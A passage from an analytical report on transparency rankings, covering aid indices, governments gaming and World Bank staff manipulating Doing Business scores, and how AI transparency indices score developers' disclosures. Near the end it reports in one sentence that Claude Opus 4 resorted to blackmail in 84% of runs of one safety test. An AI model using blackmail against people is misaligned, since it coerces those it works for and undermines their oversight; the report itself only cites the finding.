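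They also tested whether projects improved when a policy made disclosure the general rule and required a good reason for secrecy. Publish What You Fund treats this principle as a main sign of a strong policy. Adopting the principle had no detectable effect on project ratings, so ranking compilers who give donors credit for it may be rewarding words that make no difference to aid.

Research on rankings has rarely, if ever, gone this far. Heinzel and colleagues note that studies of aid transparency have mostly ranked donors or explained why they comply with transparency initiatives, with the work on access policies a notable exception. A similar test of a ranking could use the same project ratings to check whether a donor's projects improved after Publish What You Fund began to rank it. Evidence from related fields gives little reason to assume the result either way. In *Does Transparency Improve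 Governance?*, Kosack and Fung (2014) reviewed attempts to improve public services in developing countries by giving people information, and found that some were highly successful and others had little effect.

### Rankings of costlier conduct

Donors told Glennie and colleagues that continuing to publish in the IATI format cost very little once their systems were set up. By contrast, spending more on the poorest countries or letting foreign firms compete for contracts takes money or business away from people at home. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has ranked governments on this kind of conduct in two ways.

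The Center for Global Development's Commitment to Development Index has scored rich countries since 2003 on how their policies, including aid, trade and migration, affect poorer ones. According to the center's *Measuring Rich Countries’ Commitment to Development*, Finland and the Netherlands used the index as an official measure of performance, and the 2014 edition led to a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into intellectual property rules. These are the publisher's own claims, on a page that asks for donations. They are evidence that governments noticed the index, but they don't establish that the inquiry changed any law.

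The economist Ravi Kanbur reviewed the index for the Center after 15 years, found no systematic assessment of its influence, and called for one (Kanbur, 2020, *The Index Ecosystem and the Commitment to Development Index*). His own impression, which he describes as anecdotal, was that each edition caused a brief flurry in aid ministries and the press but left no clear lasting mark. One reason may be that no single indicator counted for much. The index then combined more than 100 indicators, and the heaviest, aid as a share of national income, made up only 7.1% of the total. He calculated that a government that raised its aid by a tenth, at great expense, would have improved its overall score by about 0.7%. The Center has since cut the list to a little over 40 indicators (Post, 2026, *A Ranking of "Development Friendliness"*).

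The Center's other ranking, the Quality of Official Development Assistance, concentrates on how donors give aid. Mitchell, Calleja and Hughes (2021), in *The Quality of Official Development Assistance*, scored 49 donors on 17 indicators for its fifth edition and looked back over the decade since the Busan agreement. Glennie and colleagues report similar figures from surveys of recipient governments:

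| Conduct | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid that reaches recipient countries | about 70% (2010) | about 70% (2019) | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Aid that recipients can spend on any country's firms | 74% (2010) | almost 78% (2018) | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Aid that is predictable a year ahead | 85% (2011) | 87% (2018) | Glennie and colleagues |
| Aid that appears in recipients' national budgets | 66% (2016) | 61% (2018) | Glennie and colleagues |

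Even the gain in the second row is smaller in practice than on paper, because donors' own firms still won 57% of contracts. Over roughly the same period, IATI grew from nothing to more than 1,000 publishers, according to the Center for Global Development (2021). But of the 49 largest donors, 16 published nothing through IATI in 2019, 11 covered less than half their aid, and 22 covered half or more.

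These trends can't show whether the rankings changed donors' conduct. The Center ranks nearly all the large donors, so there is no unranked group to compare them with, and conduct might have got worse without the scores. Governments also count the cost of housing refugees in the donor country as aid, which lowers the share that reaches recipients whatever an aid agency does. The figures do rule out any large general improvement that could be credited to a ranking.

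While planning its own indicator, 3ie (2019), which promotes the use of evidence in development, considered when an indicator can change conduct. People have to know about it, care how their organisation scores and be able to act on the result. The last condition probably explains much of the gap between publishing and conduct that is harder to change. An aid official embarrassed by a low score can often get a data file released, but can rarely change procurement rules or take refugee costs out of the aid budget.

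## How governments responded to governance rankings and gamed them

Unlike most aid officials, presidents and prime ministers can often change the rules behind a bad score. Many changed laws to climb Doing Business, the World Bank's annual ranking of how easy each country's regulations made it to run a company. The ranking scored regulations rather than disclosure, so it isn't evidence of whether transparency rankings lead to more useful publication. But it is one of the best-documented cases of governments working to raise a published score, and of a publisher altering the scores itself.

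### What Doing Business scored

The Bank put its first data online in 2002, added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and ranked every country from 2006. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review by the Bank's own evaluators, the report grew from five topics in 133 countries to twelve topics in 190. Ten of the twelve topics counted towards the ranking.

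For each topic, lawyers, accountants and other professionals estimated what a hypothetical company would face if it obeyed every regulation. Under "starting a business", for example, they reported how many procedures a founder had to complete, how long these took, what they cost and how much capital the founder had to pay in. A country scored better by reducing any of the four. Later editions also gave some credit for the quality of regulation, such as safety checks on buildings.

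The Bank chose to rank countries because it wanted them to compete. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The Bank also had far more power over the countries it ranked than Publish What You Fund has over donors. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), the report of a panel of outside economists who reviewed the ranking for the Bank, cites an internal estimate that 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion had used the ranking as a justification, a goal or a measure of progress. A government that improved its score might therefore have been responding to the ranking, to a loan or to both.

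### Reforms after the ranking began

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether governments made it easier to start a company once the Bank ranked them. They compared the four measures above for 134 countries before 2006 and from 2006 on. Their model gives each country its own constant and controls for the previous year's value of the measure and the country's income, growth, political system and World Bank loans, among other things.

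Every country entered the ranking at once, so there was no unranked group to serve as a comparison, as there was, however imperfectly, in Honig and Weaver's study of aid donors. Red tape was already falling in many countries. To allow for this, Doshi and colleagues ran a second version of the model that includes a steady yearly trend and looks for an extra drop from 2006. Converted from logarithms into percentages, their estimates are:

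| Requirement for starting a company | Change from 2006, no trend in the model | Change from 2006, beyond a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −9.7% | 0.0% |
| Cost | −10.9% | −5.1% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Days | −8.2% | −3.2% |

In the right-hand column, only the changes in cost and procedures are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. The percentages are first-year effects. In the model, these effects build up because about 69% of any change in cost carries over into the next year. The long-run effect on cost is −0.0522 ÷ (1 − 0.686) = −0.166 on the logarithmic scale, a reduction of about 15%. The same calculation gives about 9% for procedures.

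Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest and argue that they are hard to detect because the ranking was introduced gradually. Governments that reacted to the data in 2002 or to the lists in 2005 would have made the break in 2006 look smaller. But the model has no comparison group, so its estimate of the ranking's effect also includes anything else that sped up deregulation worldwide from 2006. For instance, the US Millennium Challenge Corporation used some of the Bank's indicators to decide which countries could receive its grants. A government that cut its registration fees to qualify was responding to the indicator, and might have done the same without the ranking.

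There is stronger evidence that governments aimed at the ranking itself. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Each reform raised a country's rank by about 1.03 places if it had a committee and about 0.55 if it didn't. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking.

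That is the most natural reading, but the Bank's list does not include the committees' start dates, and some governments may have set one up after they had already started to rise in the rankings. A committee might also make reforms more effective in practice by getting ministries to work together, which would raise a government's score without gaming.

Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries on the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. In half of those countries, an official had publicly committed the government to a particular rank. President Putin had set Russia the goal of moving from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor position before he became prime minister in 2014, and later promised to take the country from 130th place to the top 30. About a month after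 he announced the effort, officials published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government then scored India's states on its own 98-point plan so that they would compete with one another too. India later rose 30 places in a single year, and Modi gave a major speech about it.

### Why governments cared

Many governments believed that a better rank would bring in foreign investment. Doshi and colleagues tested this belief in an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, most of them portfolio managers. All of them read India's figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head, presented as those of an unnamed emerging economy. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no ranking. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

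Investors who saw a rank of 30 gave answers 1.13 points higher than those who saw a rank of 130. Compared with no ranking, a rank of 130 lowered the answers by 0.98 points, while a rank of 30 raised them by only 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. Doshi and colleagues describe the drop as significant at the 1% level in all four of their statistical tests, but their table shows that it shrinks to 0.59 points and is significant only at the 10% level once they control for the investors' experience, strategy and other characteristics.

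Real investors know much more than four facts about a country, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a rank matters to them. Doshi and colleagues say that it does not prove that a higher rank increases investment. The Bank itself considered it a misuse to treat the ranking as a guide for foreign investors, because nearly all the topics concerned a small or medium-sized domestic company. Governments were therefore putting political effort into impressing an audience for whom the Bank had not designed the score. This did not weaken the incentive, because a government only has to believe that investors care about its rank to act on it.

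### Reforms chosen for their points

Georgia is the most cited case of gaming. Its government announced that it would reach the top 20 within two years and set up working groups across ministries to pass the necessary laws quickly. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Cooley and Snyder, 2015) reports that Georgia rose from 112th place to 37th in a single year, but considers the change more cosmetic than structural. Georgia did not improve nearly as much on comparable measures, such as the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, and the reforms left major problems alone, including how the state audited companies' taxes. The paper judges the leaps made by Azerbaijan in 2009 and Rwanda in 2010 the same way.

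Cooley and Snyder also point out that Georgia saw no sustained rise in foreign investment. This is weaker evidence, because the war with Russia and the global financial crisis in 2008 would have driven investors away regardless of Georgia's regulations. The comparison with the competitiveness index isn't conclusive either. That index covers much more than red tape, so a country could make it far easier to register a company without rising in the ranking. But the comparison does rule out that the jump of 75 places reflected an equally large improvement in Georgia's economy as a whole.

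How the Bank combined its topics made such jumps possible. *Pumpkins, outliers and the Doing Business illusion*, by the think tank European Stability Initiative, explains that the overall ranking was then based on the average of a country's ranks on ten topics. In 2013, Georgia ranked 8th for starting a business and Germany 111th. That gap alone gave Georgia an advantage of (111 − 8) ÷ 10 = 10.3 places in the average, and a government could improve its rank on this topic largely by rewriting its registration rules. Georgia also ranked first for registering property, where Germany was 81st, and third for access to credit, where Germany was 28th. A small country whose government had a parliamentary majority and a few good lawyers could overtake a much richer one by concentrating on such topics.

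Changes to the rules did not always change what companies experienced. The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys ask business owners how long things took them. Alfaro and colleagues cite research that found almost no correlation across countries between the official time to start a business and the time owners reported. The two sources don't cover exactly the same thing, since the official figure includes all the steps needed to register, while the owners were asked about getting an operating licence. Even so, if both were measuring the same thing with some error, we would expect countries with quick procedures on paper to be at least somewhat quicker in practice.

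The scoring method suggests how this could happen. The Bank counted at least one day for every step that a founder couldn't complete online. A ministry that merged two forms into one would therefore cut a day from its recorded time, even if the official handling the form was as slow as before. A founder who had always paid a bribe to get around both forms would notice no difference. This is a government's version of box-ticking, done with a law instead of a published document. In later research, Alfaro and colleagues quote a review by two World Bank economists of a decade of reforms meant to help very small firms register. It found that most of the reforms increased the number of registered firms modestly at best.

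Some reforms were real improvements rather than gaming, even if governments made them to raise their rank. For example, a founder in India who used to need 27 days to register a company now needs one.

Effort shifting is harder to document. Doing Business rewarded lower taxes on companies, although governments need taxes to pay for the roads and courts that companies use. Officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and members of the Bank's board told the panel that some governments had resisted sound technical advice, particularly on tax, because following it would have lowered their scores. The panel does not say how many governments did this. The Bank seems to have accepted that the incentive was wrong, since it stopped rewarding tax cuts below a set rate and removed its measure of labour regulation from the ranking in 2010. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization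 had objected that this measure treated protection for workers purely as a cost.

The panel had also heard of several governments that tried to influence the lawyers and accountants who answered the Bank's questions, according to a passage from its report quoted in BusinessWorld. For "starting a business", 28% of countries had five or fewer contributors, and 9% had only one or two. With so few contributors, pressure on one person could change a country's result without readers of the ranking knowing.

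### How managers changed the data

The most serious manipulation took place inside the World Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report to the Bank's board by the law firm WilmerHale, draws on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. It describes the manipulation of China's rank in October 2017, when the Bank was asking its member states for more capital and needed China's support.

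The finished report placed China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China's score had improved, but countries near it in the ranking had improved more. A rating would have shown China's progress, but the ranking publicly embarrassed it. Chinese officials had been complaining to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other senior staff for months.

On 17 October, the day after the report had been cleared for printing, Kim's aides asked the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. The next day Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took charge of the matter and rejected the idea for political reasons. She asked the team to try using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their average. This also helped other countries, so the team dropped it.

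A small group then looked for answers that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting other countries. They found three, on starting a business, access to credit and paying taxes. For access to credit, the team had originally refused China full points for a law on secured loans, and now awarded more points. Experts disagreed about the law, so the change could pass for an honest judgement. Together the three changes raised China's score by less than one point, which moved it up seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

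The people named in the report dispute parts of this account. The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered anyone to change the data, and he told them his staff might have misread his interest in China's position. Georgieva, who headed the IMF by 2021, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, in a statement quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The IMF's board reviewed the allegations and kept her in office. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was then advising her, denied any part in revising it. The investigators did not believe him, because emails and the Bank's door records contradicted his account.

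In the 2020 edition, the changes raised one country's score and lowered another's. Jordan was due to head the list of countries that had improved most, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, sent an employee to Jordan to look for errors in its data. The employee found none, and the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had three of Azerbaijan's reforms left out, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list. He told the investigators that he distrusted the Azerbaijani government and thought his decision was correct. His stated concern was that the government had influenced the people who supplied its data. He may have been right about that, but he overruled his own team, which had checked and confirmed most of the reforms.

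Machen and colleagues asked why staff went along with changes they knew were improper. Some believed that the orders came from the top of the Bank and that they would lose their jobs if they refused. Those on short-term contracts also feared losing the right to stay in the United States. Djankov had told a team meeting that he had contacts in the Bank's ethics office and would find out who complained. Many of the rules for handling data were also unwritten, so employees who wanted to object had no text to cite. When Djankov changed the method weeks before publication, staff said this broke the Bank's policy, but nobody could produce the policy.

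The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on how to improve the conditions it scored, so a client's rise in the ranking made the advice look worth the money.

A publisher can also change countries' rankings by changing the formula, even when the underlying answers stay the same. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said he lacked confidence in changes to the method. The changes had improved Chile's position under conservative governments and damaged it under socialist ones, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. The Bank denied any manipulation, and Romer resigned soon afterwards. Whatever the motive, readers who saw Chile fall would naturally have blamed its government rather than the Bank's statisticians.

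### The end of the ranking and its successor

In 2013, a panel recommended that the World Bank keep the Doing Business data but drop the overall ranking. Managers refused because, they said, the ranking attracted interest and gave them an opening to discuss policy with governments. Alfaro and colleagues made the same recommendation on 1 September 2021, arguing that ranking countries "invites the type of external interference and conflicts of interest witnessed in recent years". Two weeks later, the day after the date on WilmerHale's report, the World Bank (2021) announced that it would discontinue Doing Business altogether.

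Two people quoted in Devex's *After World Bank scandal, what's the future of Doing Business* blame the ranking itself. Justin Sandefur, a member of the 2021 panel, thought that it had been "doomed to political interference", and Paul Cadario, a former Bank official, said that there would not have been the same gaming without it. Both are probably right, but dropping the ranking would also make the report less influential. The economist Steve Hanke had earlier defended the ranking against a Chinese-led campaign to remove it, because he thought that the report would be useless as a policy tool without one. Modi, for example, campaigned on India's rank rather than its average number of registration procedures. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group takes a middle position. In the lessons it drew after the cancellation, it accepts that rankings are powerful motivators, but advises the Bank not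 to use such indicators as explicit goals for its projects.

In February 2022 the Bank introduced a replacement for Doing Business, first called the Business Enabling Environment project and later Business Ready. The panel had asked it to collect more data from companies about their actual experience, give credit for public services that help business, and publish contributors' answers anonymously so that outsiders could recalculate the scores. According to Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank’s Doing Business Index* (2022), the draft design gave a more balanced picture of public and private interests, as the panel had recommended. The first edition, published in October 2024, scored countries on separate topics but did not rank them overall.

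The new design deals better with cosmetic reform than with interference. If owners report how long registration took, a government gains much less from merging two forms, and if the scores also count public services, it gains less from abolishing rules. Neither change would have protected China's data in 2017, when managers were looking for any figure they could plausibly adjust. Removing the overall rank makes interference less tempting because there is no longer an overall position to protect, but a country can still want a better score on a topic. A written rule that closed the data at a fixed date, and an outsider with the power to check every later change, would have helped the staff in 2017.

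## Writing indicators that reward information

A government usually had to change a law or a procedure to gain points in Doing Business. An AI developer can sometimes gain a point in a transparency index by adding one sentence to a document, so the wording of each scoring rule matters a lot. A good rule gives the point only when the developer tells readers something they could not have guessed, rather than merely mentioning the topic.

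### How the three indices award points

| | Aid Transparency Index (2026) | Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 35 | 100 | 37, in six domains |
| Scoring | 0 to 100 points per indicator | 0 or 1 per indicator | Letter grades |
| Weights | 1% to 5% of the total per indicator | 1% per indicator | Apparently equal for the six domains |
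| Who scores | Software, with staff checking samples | Two researchers, independently | Seven outside experts |

The Aid Transparency Index gives more weight to information that matters more to people who use aid data. Publish What You Fund assigns 1% of the total score to a project's title and 5% to its results. Planning documents and disclosure rules make up 15% of the total, and finance and budgets 25%. Basic facts about projects, details that help users combine data from different donors, and performance make up 20% each. Performance covers objectives, impact appraisals, evaluations and results.

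Each indicator earns up to 100 points before weighting. On most of them the format sets the limit: a PDF earns 16.67 points, a web page 33.33 and a spreadsheet 50. Only data in the IATI format can earn more. The formula is:

*points = 33.33 + (percentage of projects that pass the tests ÷ 1.5) × timeliness*

The donor gets the 33.33 points as soon as one project passes. Timeliness is 1 for a donor that publishes monthly with a one-month delay, and falls to 0.625 for the slowest. If 80% of a donor's projects pass and it publishes quarterly with a one-quarter delay, its timeliness is 0.925 and its score is 33.33 + (66.67 × 0.80 × 0.925) = 82.67.

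The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. Each indicator has a question, notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a good answer, and a company gets either one point or none for it.

The Future of Life Institute converts its experts' letter grades to the US GPA scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The overall scores appear to weight each domain equally, in which case the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

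### What software can check

Automated tests are hard to influence by lobbying, because the same code runs on every donor's files. They are also good at catching donors that publish just before the deadline. For 2026, the charity extended the period over which it measures how often donors publish from 12 months to 24, so a donor now loses points if it lets its data go stale between editions.

Software is much worse at judging text. A project description passes the automated test if it has at least 80 characters. The sentence "This project supports sustainable development in our partner countries and regions." has 83 and could describe almost any project.

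To catch such descriptions, the charity's staff read some of the material themselves. They check 17 indicators, which carry about 54% of the total weight. For 12 of these, they draw 12 random samples from the donor's data, and at least six must meet the indicator's definition. A description, for example, must explain what the project will do and how. A donor that fails loses all its IATI points for that indicator and can earn at most 50 points from other formats.

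The charity acknowledges that the margin of error with twelve samples is wide. A donor still has about a one in three chance of passing if only 40% of its descriptions are good enough, and about a one in six chance of failing if 60% are. A donor that passes also keeps the full result of the automated tests, even if nearly half its descriptions are empty.

The formula's starting credit has a similar weakness. Staff who search a donor's website give no points for information published for only some projects, because partial credit would reward it too much. Yet a donor that uses the IATI format gets a third of the points for a single project that passes. The format's advantage is that computers can combine the files, but that matters less if hardly anyone uses them, as in Ghana and Tanzania.

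Donors can also raise their scores by leaving projects out. The software calculates the percentage of *published* projects that pass, so a donor with 100 well-documented projects and 100 badly documented ones scores higher if it publishes only the well-documented ones. The charity considered scoring how much of its portfolio each donor publishes but found no standard way to measure it, so it investigates suspicious cases and can exclude a donor that publishes far too little.

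Indicators that score policies are even easier to satisfy with words alone. On one indicator, international bodies earn a third of the points if their disclosure policy makes openness the general rule, another third if it limits secrecy about commercial and internal matters, and the last third if it provides an independent appeals process. The indicator is worth 1.875% of the total, so each feature adds 0.625 points to the final score. Declaring openness the rule therefore earns as much credit as providing independent appeals, although Honig and colleagues linked only the appeals to better projects.

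According to Publish What You Fund's *How the Index encourages transparency*, one donor rewrote its disclosure policy to match these criteria in time for the final scoring in 2020. The charity presents this as a success, which it was if the donor created an appeals body that people could use. If the donor only added a sentence about openness, the change was close to box-ticking.

### The weight of a yes-or-no question

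Yes-or-no questions leave scorers less room to disagree than grades do. Two members of the Stanford team score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions, according to Wan and colleagues. Clearer rules probably helped, but the comparison slightly overstates their effect, because two people will nearly always agree on a company that refuses to answer. The team also publishes each company's answers with the scores and the reasons for them, so outsiders can challenge a decision.

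The main disadvantage of equal weights is that an easy disclosure earns as much as a difficult one. All 13 companies got the point for publishing their terms of use, which they need anyway for legal reasons. None got the point for disclosing how much of their training data overlapped with their test questions, which would help readers far more. Equal weights therefore encourage effort shifting, in which a company that wants a higher score for the least effort starts with documents like the terms of use.

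Weighting every question equally also gives more weight to topics with more questions. The 2025 edition has 12 questions on how developers acquire data and five on risks. When the team merged its earlier groups of questions on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, it changed how much these topics counted without setting a weight for any of them.

Publish What You Fund sets its indicator weights openly and checked them against a survey of people who use aid data. It gave performance data more weight to encourage donors to publish it, and reports that the quantity and quality of this data have risen slightly since 2018. The increase is the charity's own observation and could have other causes, but the method is sensible, because a compiler who wants the least flattering information has to give it more weight than items that are easy to disclose.

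### What experts add

Experts can recognise a paragraph that contains no information, however it is worded, and can notice when a company replaces a strong commitment with a weak one. In July 2026, the Institute's panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. A checklist that only records whether a company has a policy would give the company the same point before and after such a change.

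Companies also can't tailor their disclosures to reviewers' judgement as easily as to a published rule, but this makes the grades less useful to a company that wants to improve. A developer that loses the Stanford point for data size knows what to publish next year, while one with a C− for safety frameworks has to work out what to change from the reviewers' comments and recommendations.

Expert grades are most open to pressure on the scorers and to disputes about bias. The panel is small enough for a company to court each member, and it includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, which has little to do with how much the company discloses. A company can therefore dismiss a poor grade as the opinion of people who dislike its business, but it would struggle to dismiss a finding that it had not disclosed its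 computing power in the same way.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the latest edition with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. The Institute publishes the number beside the letter, which partly solves this, but most news reports will quote the letter.

### Empty disclosures and the 2025 revision

In the first two editions of the Stanford index, companies could earn points with text that gave readers almost no information. For example, one indicator accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues say it isn't useful to know that a language model is capable of "text generation", since every language model is. For 2025, they rewrote several indicators to define more exactly what a company has to disclose.

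The capabilities indicator now requires developers to disclose which capabilities they deliberately trained for during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful product. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's entry described its Claude 4 models as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and pointed to documents on what they do well. It got no point, because none of this identified the capabilities that Anthropic had trained for.

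The new rule is better, but a company can still satisfy it by disclosing very little information. The example answer lists coding, finding information accurately, working in several languages and using tools. Most large developers could truthfully publish that list, and a reader would learn hardly anything about how their models differ. A stricter rule could require companies to state what share of post-training went to each ability.

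The team also clarified its standard for whether outsiders can reproduce a test. A company now has to release the code and the prompts, which are the instructions it gave the model during the test. Anthropic said it used standard tests that anyone could find online, but got no point. The scorers noted that for one test, which simulates customer service at an airline and a shop, Anthropic had added instructions telling the model how to make better use of its reasoning. Anyone who ran the public version would have been running a different test. Of the 12 companies that published results on capabilities, only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard.

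The same rule works less well for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic published dozens of risk results, including on biological weapons and hacking, but kept some of the tests private. It argued that they contained hazardous information and that published questions could end up in a model's training data. Both reasons are plausible, but the indicator requires code and prompts for all risk tests, so Anthropic scored zero. IBM, which reported only seven risk scores from a single testing framework, was the only company to get the point. A developer could therefore earn it by running a few harmless public tests and skipping the sensitive ones. The indicator could avoid this by also accepting private tests that a named outside body has rerun.

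The third change was to ask for the five largest sources of each type of training data instead of a complete list, because companies had disclosed nothing on some topics. Legal departments approve five names more readily than a full list, and those five often account for most of the data. But because sources are ranked by volume, the list could omit a small collection of medical records or pirated books. Also asking about the most sensitive sources, whatever their size, would close this gap. Even with the shorter list, only IBM disclosed whom it licenses data from.

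Some answers in the 2025 reports would have been hard to score under a loose rule. AI21 Labs had earlier published estimates of the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025, it wrote that its computing suppliers had active sustainability and carbon offset programmes. The statement is relevant and probably true, but it contains no figure. Wan and colleagues count AI21 Labs among the ten companies that disclosed none of the main information on environmental impact.

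Strict wording does not remove all inconsistency between scorers. Anthropic wrote that it cleaned its training data with methods "including deduplication and classification", and lost the point partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. Google wrote that it applies its approach to releasing models "as appropriate", and that the approach "may start with testing internally" before moving to outside testers and then some users. Wan and colleagues count Google among the seven companies that disclose their release stages. Its answer describes a sequence, but a reader can't tell which stages a particular model went through.

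### Rules that can help or harm

Developers sometimes lack the information an indicator requires. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider, for instance, may not know how much electricity its training used. Since 2025, such a company can earn the point by explaining what it doesn't know and naming the supplier that does. Without this rule, companies would miss points because of their suppliers' secrecy, and some might stop taking part. Legislators can also use the answer to find out which company to ask.

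But the rule can also reward ignorance. The indicator on data workers covers their pay, location and protections, yet a developer also gets the point for saying it is not aware of how its workers are treated. Anthropic described protections for these workers but not their pay and scored zero, while a company that had never asked its contractor about them could have earned the point by saying it didn't know.

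Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned all five points for usage data, although Wan and colleagues say that no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its model. At least one of Writer's points must therefore have come from explaining why information was missing. The explanation may be reasonable, since Writer's customers run the products. But readers who see "100%" will probably assume that Writer published the data.

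Accepting secrecy clauses creates a similar incentive. A developer that doesn't disclose what it pays for licensed data can still earn the point by showing that its contract forbids disclosure. It could then write the same clause into its next contract.

A compiler can keep the benefit of these rules by counting explanations separately. A developer might have 60 indicators disclosed, 10 explained and 30 missing. Readers could then tell explanations from disclosures, and the developer would still be better off than one that ignored the question. The compiler could also require the developer to show that it had asked its supplier for the figure.

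The Stanford team usually gives no point for an explanation of why a company *chooses* not to disclose. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, argued that precise questions would largely avoid the conflict between transparency and competition. But competitors may learn more from answers to more precise questions, and the 2025 answers give little support to his argument. Google refused to disclose how much computing power it used in training, partly because the exact number could help rivals reconstruct its approach.

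In 2025, the team also gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator. Companies' answers became easier to compare, and almost all of IBM's followed the format of the examples. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which might suggest that it did so just by copying the examples.

IBM's answer on cost suggests otherwise. The example answer divides an imaginary $200 million among data, staff and computing. IBM reported about $10 million for its model: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and post-training. IBM copied the layout, but its figures are new information. Examples are riskier when the answer is a list of general categories, as with capabilities, because a company can copy the content as well as the layout. For these indicators, a compiler could describe what a good answer contains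 without writing one.

### Scoring two statements on risk thresholds

Risk thresholds show how much the choice of rule matters. Wan and colleagues define them as the levels at which a developer considers a risk too high to release a model, high enough to need extra safety checks, or low enough for normal use. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed theirs. Suppose that one developer publishes this invented statement:

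> We assess our models for severe risks before release. If a model reaches an unacceptable level of risk, we may take further measures as appropriate, which could include delaying its release.

Another publishes this one, also invented:

> Before each release, we test the model on 50 problems about making biological weapons, written by outside biologists. If it solves fewer than 10, we release it normally. If it solves 10 to 24, we release it only with a filter that blocks such questions. If it solves 25 or more, we do not release it.

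A loose scoring rule might give a point to any developer that describes a level of risk at which it would reconsider a release, while a strict one might require the developer to name the test, the result that separates one level from the next, and what it will do at each level.

| | Vague statement | Specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose rule:** mentions a level of risk that could affect release | Yes | Yes |
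| **Score under the loose rule** | **1** | **1** |
| **Strict rule:** names the test | No | Yes |
| Gives the result that separates the levels | No | Yes |
| States what the developer will do at each level | No, only what it "may" do | Yes |
| **Score under the strict rule** | **0** | **1** |

Under the loose rule, the second developer gains nothing from its extra detail and risks being accused of breaking its promise. No one can show that the first developer broke its promise, since it never made a definite one. A developer that cares only about its score therefore has reason to replace the specific statement with the vague one, a change that would lose it a point under the strict rule.

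A third developer might name its test and say what it will do but keep the exact results secret. It would score zero under the strict rule, the same as the developer that said nothing useful. Companies have complained about this. Anthropic disclosed its model's input and output types but not its size or architecture. It got no point for basic model properties and asked the team to split the indicator.

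Giving a third of a point for each requirement would solve the problem. The third developer would score 0.67 and have a reason to publish two facts even if it could not publish the last one. Making each requirement a separate indicator would also work, but risk thresholds would then count three times as much in the total. Part marks are better unless a partial answer is useless to readers, such as a test's code without its prompts, in which case an all-or-nothing rule is better.

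### Whether the statement is true and the practice good

Even under the strict rule, scorers cannot tell whether the second developer really runs its test. One Stanford indicator covers which other models a developer built its model from. Anthropic got the point by stating, without citing any document, that it develops its models independently. The statement may well be true, but a false one would have earned the same point. The aid index has the same limit. The charity's staff sometimes find a project whose map coordinates don't match its description, but they cannot tell from a file whether a clinic was built.

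A developer also earns the point regardless of how good its practice is. The second developer would still earn it with limits set so high that no model would reach them for years. Anthropic earned a point for publishing its risk results, including the finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of the runs of one test. The scorers were right to award it, because developers would learn to stop publishing bad results if they lost points for them.

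Experts who grade conduct can take both questions into account because they also read news reports and outside research. But their grades combine how much a developer discloses with how well it behaves, and readers cannot separate the two. A compiler who wants to measure disclosure alone can at least favour items that outsiders can test, such as code they can run or an appeals body they can write to. A developer that lies about such items is much more likely to get caught.

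## Collecting evidence, dealing with the ranked, and paying for the work

After choosing the indicators, the compiler has to find what each organisation has published, decide what earns points, and respond to objections. These steps change the scores substantially. Donors gained six points on average from Publish What You Fund's feedback in the 2022 and 2024 editions, and AI companies gained nearly ten by responding to the Stanford team's initial scores in 2025. The work also costs money, and the aid index is now funded by fees from organisations it ranks.

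### Two rounds of assessment for aid donors

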